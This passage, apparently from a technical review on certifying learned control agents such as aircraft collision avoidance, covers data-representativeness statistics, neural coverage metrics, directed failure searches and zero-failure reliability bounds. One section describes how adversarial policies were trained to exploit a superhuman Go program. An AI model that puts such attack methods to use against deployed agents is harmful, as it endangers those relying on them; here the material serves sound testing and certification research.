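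A more defensible reduction removes far fewer cells. It keeps the previous advisory as a variable, lets the intruder climb or descend, and excludes only unreachable heights, which leaves about 49.7 million of the 55.3 million cells. A simple simulator that ran 1,000 encounters per second could start one in each cell within 14 hours. Running them one after another in real time, at one minute each, would take 94 years. This count includes only the network's own inputs. Adding wind and sensor error, with ten intervals each, would multiply it by 100.

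### Data in the right proportions

The same team examined representativeness in a companion study. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared the simulation data with a target distribution for each parameter, and added a second system that gives horizontal advice. They began with the chi-squared test that EASA suggests. With n data points, of which Qᵢ fall in interval i, and a target share of pᵢ for that interval, the test computes

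χ² = Σ (Qᵢ − n × pᵢ)² / (n × pᵢ)

and rejects the data if χ² exceeds a threshold. The trouble is that, for a given mismatch in percentages, χ² grows in proportion to n. Suppose the intruder should be above in 50% of encounters and is above in 50.2% of the data. With 1,000 data points, χ² is 0.016, far below the threshold of 3.84. With 1.97 million, it is about 31.5, so the test rejects data that are as good as anyone could want. In the study, the test rejected every parameter, including the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. The ForMuLA project had a similar experience, with tests rejecting data that looked right on a graph.

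The test also assumes that data points are independent, as DM-07-2 requires. Consecutive rows from the same simulated flight are not independent, so 1.97 million rows contain far less information than 1.97 million separate encounters would.

Stefani and colleagues replaced the test with two measures of how large the mismatch is. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), which removes the effect of the sample size. In the example with 50.2%, it is 0.004 for both data sets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

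D = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of the data in interval i. It is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when the data lack something that the target contains. The team treats a divergence of 0.5 or more, or a V of 0.4 or more, as a fail. These limits are its own choice, as EASA sets none.

| Parameter | Intervals filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative height | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
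| Own vertical rate | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach, vertical system | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Distance to intruder | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Bearing of intruder | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

Relative height is the clearest example of data that cover nearly the whole range but in the wrong proportions. The data cover 90% of the intervals, but most of the data points lie within 500 feet of the intruder's height, while the target distribution extends to 2,800 feet.

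The measures seem to disagree about three of the parameters. The paper attributes this to the divergence being very sensitive to empty intervals. An empty interval would make the divergence infinite, so the paper assigns each one a share of one in a million. An empty interval that should hold 1% of the data then adds 0.09 to the divergence, and a handful can push the total past 0.5. With a share of one in a thousand, each would add only 0.02.

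There may be a simpler explanation, because the published values of V do not fit the formula. For the time to closest approach, a V of 0.0013 and 1.97 million rows imply a χ² of about 3. With 100 intervals, the test rejects only above 123, yet the paper reports a rejection. The paper's discussion mentions an additional division by the degrees of freedom, of which there are 99 here. Without that division, V is about ten times as large, which gives 1.7 for relative height and 2.3 for the aircraft's own vertical rate. Every parameter that fails on divergence would then also fail on V.

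A failing score doesn't necessarily mean the data are wrong. The team had no traffic records, so it assumed the target distributions from expert knowledge, and it concedes that real encounters probably cluster at small height differences. The good score for time to closest approach is no more informative, because a simulator that records an encounter at regular intervals produces equal numbers of rows for every second, whatever the traffic or the agent's behaviour. Judging whether data are representative requires a trustworthy record of real operations.

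Checking each parameter separately can also miss serious gaps. Suppose the intruder should be above in half of all encounters, and the agent's aircraft should be climbing in half. A data set in which the aircraft climbs whenever the intruder is below and descends whenever the intruder is above can meet both targets, yet contain no encounter in which the agent's aircraft moves towards the intruder's height. Stefani and colleagues leave such combinations to the completeness check, which would detect the empty cells but not cells with far too little data.

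The two studies also use different domains for the same vertical system. One covers height differences up to 1,500 feet and times up to 60 seconds, while the other covers up to 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. The studies were meant to demonstrate a procedure, so the difference does little harm, but a certifier would need one declared domain, fixed before anyone calculates coverage.

### A cell entered once is not a cell shown safe

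Even when the domain is divided soundly and the data are well proportioned, tests that cover a cell may miss a fault. In software engineering, the propagation-infection-execution model gives three conditions for a test to reveal a fault, and Stefani and colleagues apply it to their own method. The test has to execute the faulty part of the program, the fault has to make some value in the program's internal state wrong (infection), and the wrong value has to propagate to an observable output. Entering a cell meets only the first condition.

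In a learned agent, a faulty region may be much smaller than a cell. Suppose the agent gives the wrong advisory in 5% of a cell. A random test in that cell has a 95% chance of missing the faulty region. Even if the test hits it, the wrong advisory may be harmless, because the agent corrects itself a second later or the aircraft miss each other anyway. If only 2% of the wrong advisories end in a near-collision, a test judged only by its outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the fault. Finding the fault with 95% probability would take about 3,000 random tests in that cell, or 229 million across all 76,416 cells. If testers instead check each advisory against a trusted reference, they only need to hit the faulty region, which takes 59 tests per cell for the same probability.

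Stefani and colleagues accept the objection. They describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and as a complement to checks of the system's behaviour. This is reasonable where tests are the only evidence, because an empty cell means that nobody has tried the agent in those conditions. But coverage is not always necessary. If a mathematical proof shows that a property holds throughout a cell, testing that property there is redundant. A claim about the overall failure rate also does not require every cell to be full if the tests occur in the same proportions as real encounters.

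The authors also point out that treating all cells equally can direct effort towards conditions that hardly ever occur. They would let developers omit very improbable combinations if the certifying authority agrees. In aviation, that permission would need a strict limit, because a combination that arises once in ten million flight hours still occurs at 100 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. They suggest strengthening the evidence within each cell by planting faults in the system and checking whether the tests in that cell detect them.

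## Choosing test cases: coverage scores and directed search for failures

Even after a developer divides the operating domain into cells, each cell contains far more situations than anyone can test. Developers can score how much of the agent's inner workings or state space the tests exercise and add tests until the score is high, or they can search for situations in which the agent fails. Coverage scores are easy to report, but there is little evidence that raising them uncovers more faults in learned agents. Directed searches uncover many faults, though finding none is weak evidence of safety.

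### Coverage of ordinary code

Engineers derive tests for ordinary avionics software from the requirements and then measure how much of the program those tests ran. Suppose a hand-written program starts with "hold" as its advice and changes it to "climb" if the intruder is less than 30 seconds away and either below or level.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every instruction at least once. One test is enough here, such as an intruder 20 seconds away and below. Branch coverage requires every decision to come out both ways, so the developer has to add a test in which the advice stays at "hold". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. That takes four tests:

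| Test | Under 30 seconds | Below | Level | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Climb |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Hold |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Hold |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Climb |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the time, tests 1 and 3 differ only in "below", and tests 3 and 4 differ only in "level". A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

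The program that runs a neural network has hardly any branches. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The same few lines of code do this for every neuron and every input. If a programmer writes the last step as a branch ("if the total is negative, use zero"), a single input usually covers both outcomes, because it makes some totals negative and others positive. Since the branch has only one condition, this also satisfies MC/DC.

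*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) measured code coverage for 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malicious files. For every network, ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the lines of Python code. In ordinary software, an unexecuted branch points to a rule that no test has tried. A network's rules are in its weights, which are data, so full code coverage doesn't show which rules the tests exercised.

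### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (number of all neurons)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this as the counterpart of statement coverage.

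A network with three neurons shows how it works. Let h be the intruder's height in feet relative to the agent's aircraft, with negative numbers for an intruder below:

- n₁ = max(0, h)
- n₂ = max(0, −h)
- n₃ = max(0, 150 − n₁ − n₂)

The agent moves away from the intruder if n₃ is above zero and holds otherwise. As before, a manoeuvre adds 250 feet of separation, and the aircraft must pass at least 200 feet apart. With a threshold of zero, an intruder 100 feet above activates n₁ and n₃, so coverage is 2/3. A second test with an intruder 100 feet below activates n₂, and coverage reaches 100%. Both tests end safely, but if the intruder is 175 feet below, n₃ is zero, so the agent holds and passes too close.

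*TensorFuzz* (2018) lists several stricter scores that researchers have proposed. Some build on MC/DC. Another, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k sections and checks whether the tests reach every section. In the example, a developer could require each neuron to be on in at least one test and off in another. Adding a test with an intruder 300 feet below meets that requirement, but the agent passes this test too. With k-multisection coverage, if the sections for n₂ are 100 feet wide, the test at 100 feet below already covers the section that contains every failing height from 150 to 200 feet.

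A neuron coverage figure also means little without its threshold. With the threshold at 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code covered less than 34% of the neurons in any network. The complete test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84%, depending on the network. Pei and colleagues also set the threshold at zero and left out some hard-to-activate layers. Starting from 12 images, their software then took about 12 seconds or less on a laptop to generate tests that covered every remaining neuron in three self-driving networks. Full coverage under these settings is therefore unlikely to be a demanding condition for certification.

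### Whether higher scores find more faults

Pei and colleagues got mixed results from adding neuron coverage as a goal in their search for failures. Their software looks for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree, since at least one must then be wrong. They compared the search with and without the coverage goal in three experiments, each using 2,000 images of digits. Adding the goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. It also made the altered images differ from the originals by 7% to 30% more on their measure. They argue that this diversity is the real benefit, because a tester can produce any number of near-identical failures by making tiny changes to one image.

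Later studies were less favourable to coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed an earlier finding by Yan and colleagues that coverage-driven testing uncovers fewer defects than gradient-based testing, which calculates the small change to an input that most affects the network's output. But they also found that retraining a network on gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had uncovered. This is a reasonable argument for running coverage-driven tests as well, since they may find different defects.

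In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) also cite a finding by Harel-Canada and colleagues that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and even be accompanied by worse fault detection. They mainly criticize Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 score that its developers reported to be better than all earlier ones. NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the outputs, so adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

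NLC's developers kept the score from falling by updating it only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the final score is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of six combinations of network and data set, and the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

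In the same study, Kim and colleagues question how researchers evaluate such scores. NLC's developers had assumed that an ordinary test set should score higher than a set of slightly altered images on which the network's answers stay the same, because the altered images reveal no errors. Kim and colleagues planted faults to create 101 defective versions of a network. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them and the altered images detected 46. The difference is too small to show that altered images are better, but the result contradicts the assumed ranking. Kim and colleagues also point out that most studies of coverage have used only deliberately misleading images as faults, so neither side has much evidence about the mistakes that developers make in practice.

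There is even less evidence on reinforcement learning agents. Trujillo and colleagues (2020) compared neuron coverage and reward for two deep Q-networks in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. According to *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), high coverage was not associated with high reward. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) adds that extensive exploration produced the best coverage but did not help the agent earn more reward. The study used only two networks and one simple task, and it measured reward, not the number of faults that the tests found. Its results are a reason not to treat neuron coverage as a sign of a well-trained agent, but they do not show whether a high-coverage test set would detect a bad one.

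### What a projection hides

A score based on states is easier to interpret than one based on neurons, because a state describes a situation the agent was in. Kusari's pseudo-coverage projects the visited states onto a plane and counts the squares they fill, which is appealing for agents with many state variables. The projection method, t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbouring states together, but it cannot preserve the volume of the original space. On a plane with 100 squares, each square represents on average 100 of cart-pole's 10,000 cells, and a single visited state fills it. For the 20-dimensional motorway task, each square would represent 10¹⁸ cells.

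Kusari's procedure also calculates a new projection for each batch of episodes and adds the newly filled squares to the earlier count. Because t-SNE arranges each batch from scratch, the same square can represent different states in different batches, and the score could rise even if the agent only revisited old states. A developer could avoid this problem by fixing the projection in advance, but a filled square would still include many untested combinations.

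### Searching for failures

Directed testing finds dangerous situations and tests the agent in them. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022) first have a search program play the game. The program tries one action after another, backs up whenever it loses a life, and stops when it has found a route to the goal. The places on that route where it had to back up are called boundary states. Each has a safe way forward, but at least one action there can lead to a position from which no policy can escape. The testers replay the route up to a boundary state, hand control to the agent and watch its next 40 steps.

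If outcomes depend on chance, the search program has to repeat each action. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

repetitions. For a probability of 0.1 and 90% confidence, that is 22. For the 0.1% risk of a near-collision in the collision-avoidance example and 95% confidence, it is about 3,000 repetitions of every action in every state the search visits. With fewer, the search may not recognise a dangerous state as a boundary.

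STARLA (Zolfagharian and colleagues, *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022) generates test episodes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the most promising episodes, then alters and recombines them. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), the signs of a promising episode are a low reward, high uncertainty in the agent's choices, and a high probability of a fault (reaching an unsafe state), as predicted by a model that has learned from the agent's training data. Reward alone is a poor guide because a car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and receive a higher reward, as Zolfagharian explains in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024). The 2023 review also describes methods that save simulator time by using a fast approximate model,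 and others that train a second agent to cause collisions.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, ask the agent for its decision only where that decision affects safety. Their method, importance-driven testing, calculates two probabilities of staying safe from each state. The optimistic one assumes that the agent will make the best choice wherever the testers have not yet asked, and the pessimistic one assumes the worst. The importance of a state s is the largest difference that one decision can make:

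rank(s) = max over actions a and a′ of [safe(s,a) − safe(s,a′)]

where safe(s,a) is the probability of staying safe if the agent takes action a and then makes the best choices that are still open.

Suppose the collision-avoidance agent must avoid a near-collision with a probability of at least 0.99. In the 200-foot state with five seconds to go, that probability is 0.999 if the agent climbs, 0.98 if it holds and 0.70 if it descends, so the state's importance is 0.299. The method can't yet classify the state because 0.99 lies between the pessimistic estimate of 0.70 and the optimistic estimate of 0.999. It therefore checks which action the agent chooses there. The state is safe if the agent climbs and unsafe if it holds or descends. The result also narrows the estimates for all the earlier states that can lead to this one. If the intruder is 1,000 feet away instead, no action can cause a near-collision,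 so the method classifies the state as safe without checking the agent's choice.

Pranger and colleagues repeat this until every state is settled. The results of these methods are hard to compare directly, because the tasks, budgets and definitions of failure differ:

| Method | What the tester needs | Test budget | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary states (Tappler and colleagues) | A simulator that can replay a series of actions | Ten runs of each test in Super Mario Bros. | 10% of runs for the safest agent, 38% for the least safe |
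| STARLA (Zolfagharian) | A simulator and the agent's training data | The same number of episodes as random testing, in cart-pole and Mountain Car | Significantly more than random testing |
| Importance-driven testing (Pranger and colleagues) | A complete model with every transition probability | 33 questions to the agent in a grid with 196 states | All 51 unsafe states |
| Risk-guided search (Le and colleagues) | Recorded episodes and a simulator | 100 episodes per task | 94 violations in a maze, 86 in a navigation task |

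The testers deliberately put the Super Mario Bros. agent in danger, sometimes in places it might never reach by itself, so the percentages don't measure how often it fails in normal play. Tests that began a few steps before or after the boundary states found failures at two of them where the basic tests had found none.

In the grid, the agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. When Pranger and colleagues queried the states in random order, they had to query almost all 196. They also tested an agent trained from starting states all over the grid, rather than always from the same one, and it was safe in every state where safety was possible. This is evidence from a very small task that broad training coverage can improve a policy's safety, but a coverage figure does not prove that a policy is safe.

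The method also worked on drone policies that other researchers had designed to be safe, in a model with 25,517 states. In the two strongest of five wind settings, it found 15 and 775 states in which the policy was unsafe even though a safe choice existed. In one of the weaker settings, ranking the states by importance cut the total time from 30 minutes to 4.5 minutes.

For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested only a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of tests by a factor of up to five but removed the guarantee. If one state in a group of 25 is bad, testing five misses it four times out of five. The larger obstacle for certification is the need for an accurate model. Without the correct transition probabilities for wind, sensors and other aircraft, the division into safe and unsafe states may not hold in real flight.

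The risk-guided search needs no such model. In a 2025 comparison, Le and colleagues gave several methods, including this one, 100 episodes each. The risk-guided search found the most violations in the maze and the navigation task. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, a rival method called DRLFuzz found the most, 100, but its failures were much closer to the recorded episodes, at an average distance of 5.8, compared with more than 49 for the risk-guided search. Counting only violations would therefore favor DRLFuzz in that task, even though the risk-guided search found failures in less familiar situations. Some of the violations counted for the risk-guided search in any of the tasks may be false alarms, because it records a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold.

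### A superhuman Go player with a repeatable weakness

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows how a failure can survive an enormous amount of training. It learned by playing against itself, and its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. It is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the network's weights.

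Training the first attacker took about 20 processor-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to end the game too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The team blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capture it. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, the new attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

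The attacker loses to amateur Go players. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. So a failure that took up to about 2,000 processor-days to find can be easy to reproduce. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and KataGo evidently learned too little from playing itself about the ones this strategy produces. Its average results did not reveal this weakness because its usual opponent was a copy of itself that did not try the strategy.

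Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three repairs. KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to learn from each other, and they also built a Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against the repaired programs:

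| Repair | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | An attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

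A program is already superhuman when it searches about 64 positions per move. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so KataGo's original network type can't be the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains against itself. The repairs made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched deeply, but the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's training budget.

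The nine-round defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. A developer who used those attackers as a fixed test set would have seen a nearly perfect score. Once an agent has trained on the failures that a search found, passing the same tests shows only that it learned those cases. A certifier should therefore ask for a new search after every repair.

The Go result shows that an agent with excellent average performance and vast experience can still have a failure that anyone who knows about it can trigger. It can't be used to estimate how often a collision-avoidance agent would fail in ordinary traffic, because intruding aircraft normally don't try to cause a collision. But if the operating domain includes hostile drones, the certifier has to consider that someone might trigger such a failure deliberately.

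### When a search finds nothing

In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the defenders they were meant to beat. The last attacker in the series beat all of those defenders, even when the defenders searched deeply, and the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A tester who had used only the earlier attackers might have wrongly called the defenders robust.

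Le and colleagues found the same problem with a different tool. They added a safeguard that switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high, then ran a model checker on a simplified graph of the agent's behaviour. It found no violations in either the maze or the navigation task, while the risk-guided search still reported 63 and 57 respectively, about a third fewer than without the safeguard. The model checker's results also depended on how the software simplified the states. Without the safeguard, it found between 5 and 11 violations in each task, but with a standard clustering method instead, it found two in the navigation task and none in the others.

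A search that finds no failures therefore shows only that one method, with one budget and one set of starting points, did not reach one. Pranger and colleagues say that such results give no assurance of safety when the method has no proper notion of coverage, and Zolfagharian states that no testing method can guarantee finding every violation. Importance-driven testing is an exception within its model, because it continues until it has classified every state and does not rely on the absence of failures.

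Stefani and colleagues suggest planting faults to check the tests within a cell. Planted faults can also make a search that finds no failures more informative. If the search finds all of 50 randomly chosen planted faults, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it would find at least 94% of faults of that kind. Real faults may be harder to find, however. A large test set does not remove the need for this check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary test set of 10,000 images missed 57 of the 101 planted faults, although some of those may have been too slight to matter.

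A directed search does not give a failure rate by itself, whether or not it finds failures, because it deliberately tests dangerous situations more often than the agent would meet them in service. To support a claim such as "fewer than one encounter in 100,000 ends in a near-collision", testers need to run situations in realistic proportions or correct the results using real frequencies, as with unevenly filled cells.

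## How many failure-free runs support a failure rate

A claim such as "fewer than one encounter in 100,000 ends in a near-collision" is about how often the agent fails in service. The most direct evidence for it is a long series of runs that the tester draws at random from service conditions. If none of the runs fails, a short formula gives the failure rate that the series supports. This method doesn't require a list of states or visit counts, but it takes many runs to rule out rare failures.

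### The zero-failure formula

Suppose each run of a frozen agent fails with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened in the other runs. Then N runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, ten runs have a 60% chance of all passing, so ten passes are weak evidence that the agent's failure rate is below 5%. At the same failure rate, the chance that 45 runs all pass is slightly less than 10%.

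The tester chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance of passing an agent whose failure probability is at or above the limit p. The number of runs must then satisfy

(1 − p)^N ≤ δ

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for N gives

N = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. The confidence level is 1 − δ. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95% confidence N is roughly 3/p. Engineers know this as the "three over p" rule.

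| Claim | Confidence | Failure-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% of runs fail | 90% | 45 |
| Fewer than one run in 1,000 fails | 95% | 2,995 |
| Fewer than one encounter in 100,000 ends in a near-collision | 95% | About 300,000 encounters |
| Fewer than one failure per billion hours | 95% | About 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

The last row is aviation's target for catastrophic failures, with each hour counted as one run. Supporting a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, but going from 95% to 99% confidence only changes the 3 in the rule to 4.6, which is about 1.5 times as many.

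The confidence level limits the chance that a bad agent passes the test, but most of the agents that pass can still be bad. Suppose a company submits 1,000 agents, of which 10 are perfect and 990 fail slightly more often than the limit allows. At 95% confidence, about 50 of the bad agents pass along with the 10 perfect ones.

The test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p runs without a failure. An agent that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. A developer who plans to pass with no failures therefore needs an agent whose failure rate is far below the claimed limit.

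### What one failure does to the count

After k failures in N runs, the tester asks how likely k or fewer failures would be if the failure probability were p, and requires

Σ C(N,i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ δ

where i runs from 0 to k and C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. This is the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula above.

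| Failures observed | Runs to support "below 5%" at 90% | Runs to support "below one in 1,000" at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 77 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 105 | About 6,300 |
| 10 | 306 | About 17,000 |

The figures in the middle column come from *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026). One failure in 77 runs supports the same claim as none in 45. A single failure therefore does not rule out a claim, provided the tester fixed the number of runs in advance.

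GS and colleagues also suggest saving effort by starting with a few runs and adding more only while certification still looks feasible. Without a further correction, this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the tester certifies the agent after 45 clean runs but continues to 77 if there was one failure. An agent that fails just over 5% of the time then passes with a probability of about 15% instead of 10%, and a third chance at 105 runs raises this to about 18%. A tester who checks the results along the way has to set a stricter limit for each check.

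### Why the number of states does not matter

The formula contains only p and δ, so 300,000 encounters are enough whether the agent has 168 states or a continuous state with 20 dimensions. By contrast, Hoeffding's inequality required 25 trillion visits to estimate the risk of every action in the small example to within one in 100,000. Random runs need far less testing because they reach each state about as often as real operation does, so a state they never reach is probably too rare to contribute much to the failure rate.

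For the same reason, the result does not show that the agent is safe in any particular state. If a combination of events arises once in a million encounters, the agent could fail every time it arises and still meet the limit. There is a 74% chance that 300,000 encounters would never include it.

The tester can ignore the state space only if the runs are independent and match the conditions of use, in the same proportions. If every intruder in the runs flies level, for example, the runs support a failure rate only for level intruders.

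The assumption that test runs are independent is easier to violate than it looks. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider it reasonable when the system is rarely called upon and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between uses. Otherwise, they warn, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can in the worst case lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

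In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the same two researchers describe correlated runs with two numbers: the probability that a run fails, and the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. Suppose these are one in 1,000 and 90%. Failures then come in bursts of ten on average, with long clean stretches in between, and 3,000 runs have a 74% chance of containing no failure at all. The tester therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs instead of 3,000. A batch of simulated encounters that all use the same weather could fail in bursts like this.

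### Certificates for agents that nobody can inspect

CORE-RL, which GS and colleagues published in October 2026, applies exact binomial bounds to agents that a customer buys but cannot inspect. The customer can send the agent a state and receive an action, but cannot examine the network or its training. An episode counts as a failure if the agent misses its goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget. Both conditions are needed because an agent can avoid all violations by ending the episode immediately, and it can reach its goal by ignoring the safety limits.

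The team trained four agents, each with a different algorithm, on each of three simulated tasks. In one, a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In the other two, a car or a simple "point" robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Two of the algorithms include an explicit limit on safety cost. Each agent ran 10,000 episodes at every noise setting, and passed a setting if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5%.

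Only two of the 12 agents passed without noise. One of the running robots failed at its task in 1.5% of episodes but broke the safety budget in 99.8%, so it would have passed a test of performance alone. After training with a version of the same algorithm that limits safety cost, the robot failed in 0.8% of episodes, with an upper bound of 1.04%.

The team then disturbed the agents' sensor readings and commands. With random (Gaussian) noise, the best agent for the point robot failed in these shares of episodes:

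| Sensor noise | No command noise | 5% command noise | 10% command noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 38.9% | 39.7% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 67.4% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The agent passes every setting in the top row and fails all the others. GS and colleagues use the term "safe operational design domain" for the settings that an agent passes.

The team used the union bound to make all nine bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, which requires about 98.9% confidence in each. This kind of correction requires few extra runs. With no failures, supporting a 5% limit takes 88 runs per setting instead of 45.

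The joint guarantee covers one agent on one task under one type of noise. GS and colleagues tested several types, and the guaranteed confidence for the same agent falls to 70% across three of them. Correcting for all 12 agents, three noise types and nine settings would still require only 158 failure-free runs per setting.

The guarantee also applies only at the tested settings. The point robot's failure rate rises from 2.9% with no sensor noise to 38.9% at 5% noise, and the experiment doesn't show at what noise level it crosses the limit. Treating the settings between grid points as safe would require an additional argument about how quickly the failure rate can change.

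Chance can determine whether an agent close to the limit passes. The best car agent failed certification without noise, with 4.60% failures and a bound of 5.10%, but passed with 10% command noise, with 4.35% failures and a bound of 4.84%. The difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that noise makes the car safer. Averages can also hide failures. In one summary, the running robot passes under another type of noise because its nine bounds average 3.2%, although it failed in two of the nine settings. That average is meaningful only for a robot that encounters all nine settings equally often.

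CORE-RL can reject bad agents convincingly, but its tests are far smaller than aviation needs. Even 10,000 episodes without a failure would only support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 2,200 at each setting, which is 45 times the rate that the collision-avoidance example allows.

### Two arguments that testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Engineers faced this problem long before they had to certify learned agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel.

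Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first bugs. A flight system that processes ten inputs per second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach that level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

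Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the returns diminish. Testing tends to reveal the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. They also show how little a clean record proves about the future. If an observer starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

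t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%. Likewise, an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires observing a billion first.

Running several programs and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. Two agents trained in the same simulator would probably share its gaps.

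Neither paper rules out statistical testing for more modest targets. In a later comment, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them. The reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

### What prior evidence can add

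The formula t₀/(t₀ + t) assumes the observer has no prior knowledge, but a developer usually has some, for example from simulation, proofs about parts of the system, or experience with similar products. Bayesian statistics combines such prior belief with test results.

In an example that Littlewood and Strigini calculated, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failure, after testing it for only 1,000. The observer must already be 46% confident before the test, so 1,000 failure-free hours add only four percentage points.

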